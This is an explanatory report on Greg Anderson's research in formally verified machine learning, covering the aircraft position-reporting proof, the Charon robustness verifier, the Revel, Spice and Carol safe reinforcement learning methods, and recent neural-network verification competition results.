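# Greg Anderson, computer scientist: career and research on provably safe machine learning

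## Who is Greg Anderson, and what problem does he work on?

Greg Anderson is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at Reed College in Portland, Oregon. His research combines machine learning and programming languages, and on his website he describes his main interest as proving that systems with learned components are safe. His main results are Charon, a tool for proving that a neural network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly, and Revel and Spice, two methods for keeping an agent safe while it learns by trial and error. The paper on Charon won a Distinguished Paper award in 2019 at PLDI, a major conference on programming languages.

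Engineers already use neural networks in cars, drones and medical diagnosis, where a mistake can kill. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. But computer scientists developed their proof techniques for programs that people write line by line, and those techniques work poorly on neural networks. Most of Anderson's research is about getting around this problem.

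### Virginia and NASA

Anderson earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and mathematics at the University of Virginia, according to Reed College's *Faculty Profiles*. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (2023), he calls John Knight his first research mentor. Knight had spent seven years at NASA's Langley Research Center before he came to Virginia in 1981, according to Virginia Magazine's *In Memoriam* (2017). The University of Virginia (2007) described Knight's subject as computing systems whose failure can kill people or lose a great deal of money, such as avionics and medical devices. Anderson also thanks César Muñoz and Aaron Dutle, both of NASA Langley, for introducing him to formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. He credits these three people, and his time at Virginia and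 NASA, with turning him toward research.

The central technique among them is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or controller meets a stated property on every input covered by the proof. Anderson's paper with Muñoz, Dutle and three others is a good first example, though it doesn't involve machine learning. It is about the Compact Position Reporting algorithm, which aircraft use to report their positions to each other.

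Aircraft broadcast their positions in short radio messages that leave only 35 bits for latitude and longitude. If an aircraft sent each full coordinate in 17 bits, the position would be off by more than 300 metres. The algorithm reduces the error to about 5 metres with the same number of bits by leaving out the part of the position that hardly changes from one message to the next. For latitude, it divides the globe into zones of 6 degrees and each zone into 131,072 bins, and the aircraft sends only the number of its bin. Every zone has a bin with that number, so the receiver has to work out which zone the aircraft is in. It can use a recent position nearby. Without one, it uses two messages, one encoded with 60 zones to the full circle and the other with 59.

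An aircraft at 40 degrees north is two-thirds of the way up its zone on the first grid and five-ninths of the way up on the second. The receiver computes 59 × 2/3 − 60 × 5/9 = 6, which is the zone number on the first grid, counting from zero at the equator. Zone 6 starts at 36 degrees, and adding two-thirds of a zone gives 40.

Pilots and manufacturers nevertheless reported wrong positions. Dutle, Muñoz and two colleagues had already proved in 2017, without Anderson, that the published requirements did not guarantee correct decoding even if a computer never rounded numbers. They also proved that slightly stricter requirements did. Rounding causes further errors because the formulas repeatedly cut numbers down to the whole number below. If a value that should be 1 is stored as 0.999999, cutting it down gives 0. *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, by Dutle, Moscato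 and colleagues, gives the example of an aircraft at latitude −77.368 degrees and longitude 180 degrees, which a standard implementation in single-precision arithmetic placed about 1,500 nautical miles from its true position.

Anderson co-wrote this last paper, which came out in 2021, when he was already a doctoral student in Texas. The team extended the 2017 proof from messages sent in flight to all four types of position message, and verified two implementations in C, one of them new. They used a proof assistant called PVS to show that their simplified formulas are mathematically equivalent to the algorithm in the standard. They then used Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, to show that the code computes what the formulas require, either exactly or to within half a bin. For one lookup table, they had the computer check every possible input, about 62 million. While attempting the proof,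 they also found a mistake in their own draft, a subtraction that could drop below zero in a format with no negative numbers.

According to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm* page, the two programs became the reference implementations in the international standard. The proof behind the guarantee assumes that the position fed into the algorithm is exact. Dutle and colleagues also concede that a user has to trust the chain of tools, since one of the automatic provers produces no certificate that an outsider could check. They thought that trust reasonable partly because the program is simple, with no loops or pointers.

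### Austin

Anderson spent about six years on his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, under two supervisors. One was Swarat Chaudhuri, whose *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists learning-based approaches to programming and formal reasoning, and the use of symbolic methods to make learning systems more transparent and secure. Chaudhuri had also co-written AI2, a 2018 tool for analysing neural networks that Charon builds on. The other supervisor was Işıl Dillig, who had worked with Chaudhuri for years on program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs, for instance from examples of what they should do. From 2019 to 2023 the two held a million-dollar grant from the US National Science Foundation for work on provably safe deep learning. The grant's title pairs automated formal reasoning with continuous optimisation, which also describes Charon. Chaudhuri dates his co-supervision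 from spring 2020, shortly after he moved to Austin from Rice University, but he and Anderson had already published together in 2019.

In the acknowledgments, Anderson describes his supervisors' research groups, UToPiA and Trishul, as critical to his success. He gives particular credit to Xinyu Wang, a fellow researcher, for helping him get started. He wrote his first paper on program synthesis with Wang, and it appeared in 2018. In spring 2022 he taught the university's course on neural networks. The remaining members of his dissertation committee were Joydeep Biswas, who had worked with both supervisors on software for controlling robots, and Rajeev Alur, who had supervised Chaudhuri's doctorate. Anderson submitted the dissertation in May 2023 and started at Reed that autumn.

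### Why networks resist proof

The technique that runs through the dissertation is abstract interpretation: analysing a whole set of inputs at once by tracking a simpler shape that is sure to contain every possible result. The simplest shape is an interval, a lower and an upper bound. Take a program of two lines, whose input x may be any number from 0 to 1:

    y = 2x + 1
    z = y − x

The analysis puts y between 1 and 3, and then z between 0 (the smallest y minus the largest x) and 3 (the largest y minus the smallest x). These two steps prove that z is never negative for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. But the bounds on z are loose, because the program actually computes x + 1, which always lies between 1 and 2. The analysis can't prove that z stays below 2.5, because its bounds on x and y leave out the fact that the two rise together. As is usual in abstract interpretation,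 the analysis never misses a possible result, but it may include impossible ones and so fail to prove something true.

Neural networks make this trade-off much worse. A typical network alternates between computing weighted sums of its inputs and replacing negative results with zero. Anderson's dissertation includes a tiny network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A programmer could write this function in one line, but the network adds its inputs to get s, then computes a = max(s, 0) and b = max(s − 1, 0). It gives the answer "0" a score of 1 − a + 2b and the answer "1" a score of a − 2b, and outputs the answer with the higher score.

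Suppose each input may lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The network then always answers "1", as a little algebra confirms, but interval analysis cannot prove it. Interval analysis puts s and a between 0.6 and 1.4, and b between 0 and 0.4. The resulting range is −0.4 to 1.2 for the "0" score and −0.2 to 1.4 for the "1" score. These ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot rule out that the network answers "0" for some inputs.

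Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, so one can split the problem into cases by hand when there are two units, but a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns to consider. An ordinary program may also have many paths, but a person gave it its structure for a reason, and an analyser can often exploit that. The weights of a trained network have no such structure. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), the paper on Revel, reports that the best existing techniques could not verify any of the networks in its benchmarks within half an hour. A training run that relied on such proofs would need them repeatedly.

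Testing is not enough, because the failures can be rare and strange. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. A classifier rules them out within a stated region around an example if it gives every input in that region the same label, a property called local robustness. The claim about the exclusive-or network is a small case of local robustness.

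### Agents that act

Anderson's other main subject is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy, and in this work the policy is mostly a neural network. This subject is harder than classification, where one proof about one network may be enough, because the network acts on the world and keeps changing. A robot might earn reward for crossing a room quickly, with some states, such as touching a person, declared unsafe in advance.

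Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, and let C(π) be the probability that an agent following it enters an unsafe state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest R(π). The safe version also requires C(π) to be at most some small number δ. This condition applies only to the final policy, but during training the agent tries out a series of policies π₀, π₁, … to gather data. A robot could hit people while learning not to and still satisfy the condition. Safe exploration therefore requires C(πᵢ) ≤ δ for every policy used during training. If δ is zero, the agent must never enter an unsafe state, and guaranteeing that requires a proof.

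Proving each network in the series safe is infeasible, for the reasons above. Anderson instead uses a shield, a component that replaces an agent's proposed action when that action could lead to an unsafe state. In the basic design he describes, the shield relies on a second, simpler controller that is provably safe but may not be very good at the task. Before the network's action takes effect, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could keep the system safe from the resulting state onward. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over for that step. The proof concerns only the monitor and the simple controller, so it still holds however much training changes the network.

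Anderson calls such a combination neurosymbolic, the general term for joining a neural network with a structured program that can be analysed. Earlier researchers had used fixed shields that they built before training began. Much of Anderson's work is about improving the shield while the agent learns.

### The case for combining the two

Anderson generalises this in the introduction and conclusion of his dissertation. He argues that machine learning solves problems that earlier algorithms could not, but does not by itself provide the safety one would want before giving it control of anything dangerous. Program analysis provides that safety, but does not by itself scale to systems of this size. He proposes combining them, "allowing the two fields to support each other". Charon uses machine learning to help choose how a program analyser approaches a proof. In his work on agents, he uses an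 analysable program to constrain a network that cannot itself be analysed.

His strongest argument against relying on learning alone is that errors can enter in two ways. Many statistical approaches to safe learning build a model of the environment, then use another statistical method to find a policy that is probably safe according to that model. The model may be inaccurate, and the policy may be unsafe even if the model is right. A shield that uses proofs to check actions against the model removes the second source of error, but the first remains unless somebody can supply a correct model beforehand.

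That condition limits how far the combination achieves both aims. Revel proves safety, but needs a trustworthy description of the environment before training starts. Spice, which Anderson and his supervisors presented in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022), learns the description during training, so it guarantees safety only with high probability. A last method in the dissertation, meant for more complex environments, relies on neural networks to judge safety and gives a still weaker guarantee. Anderson acknowledges this and presents the three as a spectrum. So the conclusion seems right as a direction for research, but his results by 2023 look more like a set of trade-offs between the strength of a guarantee and the range of systems it can cover.

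Anderson's public statements found for this report are technical, and include no talk, interview or post on AI risk or policy. The closest is a short statement on broader impact in the Revel paper, which he wrote with three co-authors. They hope their method will help bring reinforcement learning to robots and autonomous vehicles, but warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write, and that a user who describes the environment or the safety rule wrongly may come away with "an unwarranted sense of security".

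## How did he use machine learning to guide proofs?

How well abstract interpretation works depends on which facts or shapes it tracks, and somebody has to choose them. In his first two papers on machine learning at Austin, Anderson and his co-authors had a computer learn to make this choice from a few training problems.

### Learning which facts to track

In *Learning Abstractions for Program Synthesis* (2018), Wang, Anderson, Dillig and Ken McMillan applied the idea to programs that a computer writes from examples. Suppose a user wants a program that turns "CAV" into "CAV2018", and one candidate appends "18" to its input. The result has five characters instead of seven, so the candidate is wrong, and so is every other program that appends two characters. A synthesiser that tracks the lengths of strings can reject all of them at once. Blaze, a synthesiser introduced in *Program Synthesis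 using Abstraction Refinement* (2017), narrowed its search in this way, but an expert had to specify which facts to track and how each operation changes them.

The 2018 tool, Atlas, learns both the facts and how operations affect them. It starts with no facts and has Blaze propose a program. If the program is wrong, Atlas proves that it fails and picks out the facts used in the proof, such as "the length of this string is not 7". It then replaces the 7 with a blank to make a template for later problems. To learn how operations affect such facts, Atlas runs them on sample inputs and solves a system of linear equations. For example, it finds that the length of two joined strings is the sum of their lengths. A second training problem, turning "510.220.5586" into "510-220-5586", adds facts about the character at a given position. Blaze then solves a third problem without needing new facts. On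 both kinds of task tested, string and matrix transformations, Blaze performed better with the learned facts than with the hand-written ones.

### Local robustness

Charon applies the same approach to neural networks. Anderson, Shankara Pailoor, Dillig and Chaudhuri presented it in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) as a tool for proving or refuting local robustness. In a footnote to his dissertation, Anderson says he contributed the main ideas, the theoretical analysis and most of the implementation.

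To be locally robust on a region, a network must give the required label a strictly higher score than any other for every input in it. The dissertation gives a small example with one input, x, and two labels:

    a = max(x − 1, 0)
    b = max(2x + 1, 0)
    score of label 0 = 2a + b + 1
    score of label 1 = −a + b + 2

When x is between −1 and 1, a is zero and label 1's score is exactly 1 higher than label 0's, so the network is robust on that region. It is not robust on the region from −1 to 2. Above x = 1, the scores for labels 0 and 1 simplify to 4x and x + 4, so label 0 has the higher score once x exceeds 4/3. At x = 2, for example, the scores are 8 and 6.

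The margin is the score of the required label minus the best competing score. Here the margin is 1 − 3a. An input with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample.

### How Charon works

Charon first searches for a counterexample using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin while keeping it inside the region. If the margin reaches zero, Charon returns that input and stops. But a failed search doesn't prove that the region has no counterexample. On the region from −1 to 2, a search that starts at the midpoint, 0.5, stays there because the margin is flat for every x below 1.

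If the search fails, Charon attempts a proof in a chosen abstract domain, meaning a family of shapes for enclosing sets of values. Intervals require the least computation. On the region from −1 to 1, they bound b between 0 and 3, so the score of label 0 lies between 1 and 4 and that of label 1 between 2 and 5. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Zonotopes are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that also record how quantities vary together. They capture the fact that both scores contain the same b, which cancels out when the scores are compared, so the proof succeeds immediately, whereas intervals would need at least three cuts. Charon can also enclose the values in several intervals or zonotopes instead of one, which is more precise but slower.

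If the proof fails too, Charon cuts the region in two and starts again on each part. It reports the whole region as verified only if it verifies both parts. For example, suppose it cuts the region from −1 to 2 at 0.5. Charon proves the left part with a zonotope. On the right part, it searches from the new midpoint, 1.25, and follows the slope to a counterexample at x = 2. Cutting helps because the analysis is more precise on a smaller region and the search gets a new starting point.

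Anderson also works through the exclusive-or network, with each input between 0.3 and 0.7. A zonotope proof fails on the full square, so Charon cuts it twice to make three rectangles. It then proves two of them with zonotopes and the third with plain intervals.

### The learned policy

The running time depends heavily on which domain Charon uses and where it cuts. A precise domain wastes time on an easy region, while a crude one leads to many extra cuts on a hard region. There is no obvious rule for making these choices, so Charon learns one, called a verification policy.

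The policy takes four numbers as input: the distance from the centre of the region to the point where the counterexample search ended, the margin at that point, the steepness of the network there, and the average width of the region. A table of learned weights turns these into five outputs. Two of them select the domain, which can use intervals or zonotopes, and set how many shapes to use. The other three determine whether Charon cuts across the region's longest side or across the input with the most influence on the required label's score, and where it places the cut between the centre and the point where the search ended.

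Ordinary gradient methods are poorly suited to learning these weights because a tiny change in a weight can switch the domain and abruptly change the running time. Each trial also takes a lot of computing time. Anderson and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next weights to try, favouring those whose predicted performance is good or still uncertain. They scored each set of weights by its total running time on the training problems, counting any problem not solved within 700 seconds as 1,400 seconds.

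Anderson and his coauthors trained the policy on only 12 problems, all about one network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They suspect that so few were enough because the policy takes so few numbers as input that it has little room to overfit. They then used the policy on image classifiers, which are very different networks.

Charon's learned policy only selects what to try next, and the abstract interpreter still has to prove every piece. A bad policy can therefore slow Charon down but cannot make it accept a false proof. This seems to me the design's most attractive feature, because nobody has to verify or even understand the learned weights to trust a positive answer.

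### What the guarantee covers

Charon is sound, meaning that any property it verifies holds for every input in the region, provided that its abstract interpreter is sound. The basic procedure might never stop, because gradient descent may keep missing a real counterexample however small the region gets. Charon therefore also stops when it finds an input whose margin is at most δ, a small positive number that the user chooses. Negative answers are slightly weaker as a result, since such an input may only come close to violating the property. Anderson and colleagues prove that this version always finishes, either by verifying the property or by returning such an input. They call this δ-completeness.

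In the one-input example, the margin at x = 1.3 is 0.1. With δ set to 0.1, Charon could return 1.3 as a counterexample on the region from −1 to 1.3, although the network gives the right label everywhere in that region. A smaller δ makes such false alarms rarer.

The proof that Charon finishes rests on two assumptions. Every cut must shrink the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor λ below 1, and the diameter of the computed output shape must be less than some constant K times that of the input region. After k rounds of cutting a starting region of diameter D, the output shape's diameter is therefore less than K·λᵏ·D, which eventually drops below δ/2. If the search has not stopped Charon by then, the search has ended at an input whose margin is above δ. Every score in the output shape is within δ/2 of the corresponding score at that input, so the required label has the highest score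 throughout the shape and the proof succeeds. Charon may still take a long time to finish, because k rounds can produce up to 2ᵏ regions.

### The 2019 tests

Anderson and his coauthors tested Charon on 602 problems from seven networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. Six of the networks were fully connected, with at most nine layers of up to 200 units, and one was convolutional. In each problem, pixels above some brightness threshold could be brightened to any level up to the maximum, while the others stayed fixed. Every tool had 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

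Charon solved 59.7% more problems than a version of AI2 that used up to 64 zonotopes at once, and was 6.15 times as fast on the problems both solved. Compared with a version that used one zonotope, Charon solved 84.7% more problems but was only 1.12 times as fast on the problems both solved. Anderson and his coauthors had no access to the original AI2, so they reimplemented it from its published description using the same analysis library as Charon.

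Two other tools, ReluVal and Reluplex, could not handle the convolutional network. On the remaining 585 problems, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. It also solved every problem that ReluVal did. Charon refuted 123 of the properties, while Reluplex refuted one and ReluVal refuted none.

These refutations are good evidence for including a counterexample search, but the evidence for the learned policy is weaker. On the properties that hold, ReluVal, which follows a hand-written strategy, solved 35% to 70% as many as Charon. But ReluVal also uses a different abstract domain, which Charon's library did not support, so the gap can't be attributed to learning alone. A cleaner test would have run Charon with a fixed, hand-written policy.

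### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Charon's results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 30 sets of problems and 13 tools, which do not include Charon.

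The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck's developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
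| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |

When researchers first tackled the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds each. A network's size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems for the large VGG16 network change only one pixel, while the transformer problems are hard even though the networks have only two or three layers. The success rates also understate what the tools can do, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets exclude problems that a simple method could already prove.

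Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs some caution because the set contains almost no properties known to be false, so a tool that wrongly reports proofs would be hard to detect. On other sets, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs is a long-term goal.

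Several of Charon's ideas are still in use. NNV and SuperSimple search for counterexamples before attempting a proof, and SuperSimple uses the same kind of gradient search as Charon. PyRAT, CORA and Vibecheck use zonotopes. Splitting is also standard, but PyRAT splits the input region only for smaller problems. On large networks it splits on the units instead, treating the cases where a unit is on or off separately. Splitting the input region one pixel at a time is slow when an image has thousands of pixels.

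Optimisation and abstraction are also still closely linked in α,β-CROWN, but differently than in Charon, which used gradient descent only to look for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN bounds each unit with linear functions and uses gradient ascent on graphics processors to make those bounds as tight as possible.

The learned policy has had less obvious success. Nothing like it appears in the descriptions of the four leading tools in 2026, but the idea has not disappeared. Anderson and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Verifying Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, by both members of the NeuralSAT team and a third author. Ladner and colleagues also cite work by Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

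### Robustness over time

Charon proves a property of a single decision, but an agent makes a long series of decisions. A small error in what it observes can change its action, which changes the next state and everything after it. Chenxi Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri studied this problem in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023), presented at the SaTML conference in 2024.

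Their method, Carol, learns a model of the environment while it trains the agent. It uses abstract interpretation to follow a set of possible states through the policy and the model, step by step, allowing for an adversary who disturbs the agent's observations within a fixed limit. This gives a lower bound on the total reward the agent will collect. The bound is differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to raise it. Charon uses learning to help the analyser find a proof about a finished network, whereas Carol uses the analysis to train a network that is easier to verify, and then to certify it.

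Anderson and his colleagues tested Carol on four simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Carol's policies had much higher certified lower bounds on reward than those from two leading methods for robust reinforcement learning, and performed about as well under actual attacks. Unlike Revel, which avoids verifying the network, Carol analyses it directly. However, its certificate concerns reward under disturbance and depends on how accurately the learned model describes the real environment.

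## How can an agent learn by trial and error while obeying a safety rule?

Revel and Spice both keep an agent safe with a shield that improves during training. The shield relies on an environment model, a description of which states can follow a given action in a given state. A person writes Revel's model in advance, while Spice learns its own.

An example from Anderson's dissertation works for both. A car must reach the end of a straight road as quickly as possible without exceeding a speed of 1. At each step it chooses an acceleration a, and its speed v changes to

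    v' = v + 0.1a + noise

where the noise lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Any speed above 1 is a safety violation.

### Revel

Anderson and his two supervisors developed Revel with Abhinav Verma and presented it in 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Revel relies on an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and that the agent cannot leave while following a given policy. An agent that follows the policy from the start therefore stays safe however long it runs.

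Suppose the car starts at rest and a controller sets a = 0.8 − v, which speeds the car up when v is below 0.8 and slows it down when v is above 0.8. The next speed is then 0.9v + 0.08, plus noise. If v is at most 1, the next speed is at most 0.9 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.99. The set of speeds up to 1 is therefore an inductive invariant for this controller.

Revel uses a controller of this kind as its shield and combines it with the network:

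    if every possible next state under the network's action is in the invariant:
        use the network's action
    otherwise:
        use the shield's action

At a speed of 0.9, Revel lets the network accelerate the car by 0.5, because the next speed is at most 0.96. An acceleration of 1 could take the car to 1.01, outside the invariant, so Revel replaces it with the shield's action, 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The car stays inside the invariant in both cases, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Revel checks only the action the network has just proposed, whereas verifying the network would mean checking its action in every state it might encounter.

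### How Revel learns

Training repeats three steps, which Anderson calls lift, update and project. In the lift step, Revel trains a network to imitate the current shield. The imitation may be poor, but safety depends only on the shield and the invariant. In the update step, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to earn more reward, again without changing the shield or the invariant. In the project step, Revel looks for a provably safe shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible. This step does require proofs, but only about the shield, which has a much simpler form than a network. The shield divides the states into regions and applies one linear rule in each.

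Suppose the network has learned to drive close to the speed limit, and Revel searches for a better shield of the form a = c − v. Raising c above 0.8 brings the shield closer to the network's behaviour. But from a speed of 1, the next speed could be as high as 0.9 + 0.1c + 0.01, which stays within the limit only if c is at most 0.9. The fastest safe shield of this form is therefore a = 0.9 − v.

Revel finds such rules by gradient descent. Before each step, it draws a box around the rule's current coefficients and trims away any unsafe controllers it finds, until abstract interpretation proves that every controller left in the box is safe. It then adjusts the coefficients to imitate the network better, and moves them back into the box if they have left it. Revel therefore has to verify only the controllers near its path, not the whole set of safe ones. It also tries splitting a region in two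 and fitting a separate rule to each part, and keeps the split if the imitation improves.

Anderson and colleagues prove a bound on Revel's regret, the average gap in cost between the shields it produces and the best shield of the permitted form. The bound gets worse the more often the shield intervenes. When the shield acts, the outcome does not depend on the network's proposed action, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. More rounds of training do not remove this part of the error. The proof also assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which implies that a policy no small change can improve is the best one available. Real control problems may not meet this assumption, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what slows learning than for guaranteeing success.

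### What the proof costs

Anderson and his co-authors tested Revel on ten simulated control problems, including variants of the car, robots avoiding obstacles, a pendulum, and a car following another without hitting it. They compared it with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm to which they added a penalty for safety violations, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which is designed for safe exploration but doesn't guarantee it. Both broke the safety rule in eight of the ten problems, and in one of them DDPG broke it almost 5,000 times per run. Revel provably never broke the rule in any of the ten.

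Revel achieved this safety without losing much reward. It matched or beat DDPG on seven problems. On four problems, it also beat a version of itself that never changed its first shield, twice by a wide margin. In the car-following problem, the fixed-shield version braked earliest and so followed less closely, while DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed. Revel braked later than the fixed-shield version and still avoided a crash.

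On the eight slower problems, building shields took about 87% of Revel's training time on average. For a noisy car moving in two dimensions, the shields took about seven hours and the network took 16 minutes. The pendulum and car-following problems were much quicker because their safety rules are simpler.

The guarantee also depends on work done by hand. For each problem, the researchers wrote a piecewise-linear worst-case model that replaces curves such as sines with upper and lower bounds. The proof applies only to this model, so if the car's real noise could reach 0.05, the shield 0.9 − v could let it go from 1 to 1.04 even though the proof contains no mistake. They also built the first shield and its proof by hand. In the tests, the guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant, while the definition requires safety for an unlimited number of steps.

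### A shield that helps with the task

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, including Dillig, address the problems of building a shield in advance and of learning while it intervenes. They argue that traditional shields tend to need too much computation to be widely usable, and start from a different design, model predictive shielding, which doesn't require computing an invariant beforehand. It simulates each proposed action to check whether a simple backup controller, such as one that brakes to a halt, could still bring the agent safely to rest afterwards.

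They object that the backup in this design ignores the task. A robot stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around, and it may never learn to get past. Their version replaces the backup's action with the first step of a short plan. A planner looks five steps ahead, considers only states from which the backup could still rescue the agent, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. It uses the network's estimate for rewards beyond the five steps. If the planner finds no such plan, the old backup acts.

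The network also learns from these interventions, because the training data include a large penalty for the rejected action, along with the planner's action and its result. This addresses the weakness behind Revel's regret bound, which is that the network learns nothing from a shielded step. Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost during interventions that shrinks exponentially with planning depth, given unlimited search. Each extra planning step multiplies the bound by the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.99, five steps reduce it by only about 5%.

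The new method earned more reward than Revel on all five problems where they tested both, although Revel's results varied a lot between runs. They did not run Revel on their eight problems with moving obstacles because it would have needed a worst-case model that is hard to write. Overall, their method overrode the network 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding.

This is an advance in performance, but the guarantee has a stricter condition than Revel's because Banerjee and colleagues assume a perfect model with no randomness. Even the car's noise of 0.01 would violate that assumption. Planning also took about 0.4 seconds per shielded step, which would be slow for a moving vehicle, though they expect faster code to help.

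### Spice

Spice, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, learns its model in rounds. The agent acts for ten episodes, and Spice fits a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It uses this model to simulate 70 more episodes for training the network and to build the shield for the next real episodes. It updates the model and the shield as more data come in. Spice has no model in the first round, so the agent acts without a shield or any guarantee of safety. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting from a cautious model instead and refining it over time.

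The shield computes weakest preconditions. A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition that, if it holds before a program runs, guarantees a stated condition afterwards. For example, if a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. Spice treats the environment model as the program and works backwards from the safety rule to find the actions the agent may take now.

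Suppose the car is travelling at 0.9 and Spice looks two steps ahead. Both of the next two speeds must be at most 1. With the noise at its worst, this gives

    0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1             so  a₀ ≤ 0.9
    0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1     so  a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

where a₀ is the acceleration now and a₁ the one after. Spice then chooses the allowed a₀ closest to the network's proposal, as long as some a₁ can follow it. If the network proposes 1, Anderson gives the answer as 0.8. That is right if accelerations cannot be negative, as the figure in the dissertation implies, because a₁ is then at least zero. If the car may brake, it can accelerate by 0.9 now and by −0.1 at the next step, so the answer is 0.9. Either way, Spice changes the proposal only as much as it must, whereas Revel would hand control to a separate controller.

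The calculation is this easy because the car's model is linear. For other models, Spice uses a linear approximation around the current state, with an error margin added. It also has to simplify safe regions with awkward shapes. Suppose a robot is safe if it is east of one line or south of another. Choosing which condition to meet at each of five steps gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Spice considers only two, staying east throughout or staying south throughout. This rules out some safe plans, but the robot can still cross from one region to the other where they overlap.

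### What Spice guarantees

Anderson proves that the state after i shielded steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, where δ is the largest probability that the model's prediction is off by more than a stated margin. The bound applies within the safety horizon, which is the number of future steps the shield checks. If δ is 1%, the bound is about 95% after five steps.

The theorem assumes that the model is this accurate for every state and action, that the linear approximation encloses the model's predictions everywhere the agent could reach within the horizon, and that a safe sequence of actions exists. The first assumption is the hardest to check because it includes states the agent has never visited.

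Anderson compared Spice with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, a version of Spice whose shield is a neural network trained to predict whether an action will eventually lead to a violation. That shield draws new actions from the policy until one looks safe enough. The table shows the violations during training, leaving out two problems with cars on a straight road, where no violations occurred under any method.

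| Problem | CPO | CSC-MBPO | Spice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle to one side | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

On average, Spice had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO, while earning about as much reward as CSC-MBPO and usually close to as much as CPO. These averages are geometric means of ratios, and two problems, the mountain car and the obstacle to one side, dominate them. Without those two, Spice averaged 64% fewer violations than CPO and only 8% fewer than CSC-MBPO. The evidence that Spice is safer than CPO is therefore strong, but its advantage over CSC-MBPO's learned safety predictor depends heavily on the problem.

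CSC-MBPO did better than Spice in car following, car racing and the obstacle problem. Anderson suggests this may be because Spice's linear approximation can be inaccurate and because Spice checks only five steps ahead, while CSC-MBPO's neural predictor estimates danger over the long term.

### Why not look further ahead?

A horizon of one step is usually too short because the agent can end up in a state with no safe action left. For example, if the car cannot brake, a one-step check at 0.9 allows an acceleration of 0.9. The speed may then reach exactly 1, and noise could then push it over the limit. A longer horizon did reduce violations in the problem with an obstacle to one side.

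But in several problems, very long horizons also increased violations. Errors in the model and the linear approximation add up with each step, so the shield has to allow for a wider range of outcomes. In the example, noise can add up to 0.01 to the car's speed at each step. If the car can't brake, an 11-step check at a speed of 0.9 rejects even an acceleration of zero, because the speed might reach 1.01. When no action passes, Spice uses a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the agent safe. Anderson found that five steps worked well for most of the problems, though tuning the horizon for each one could improve the results.

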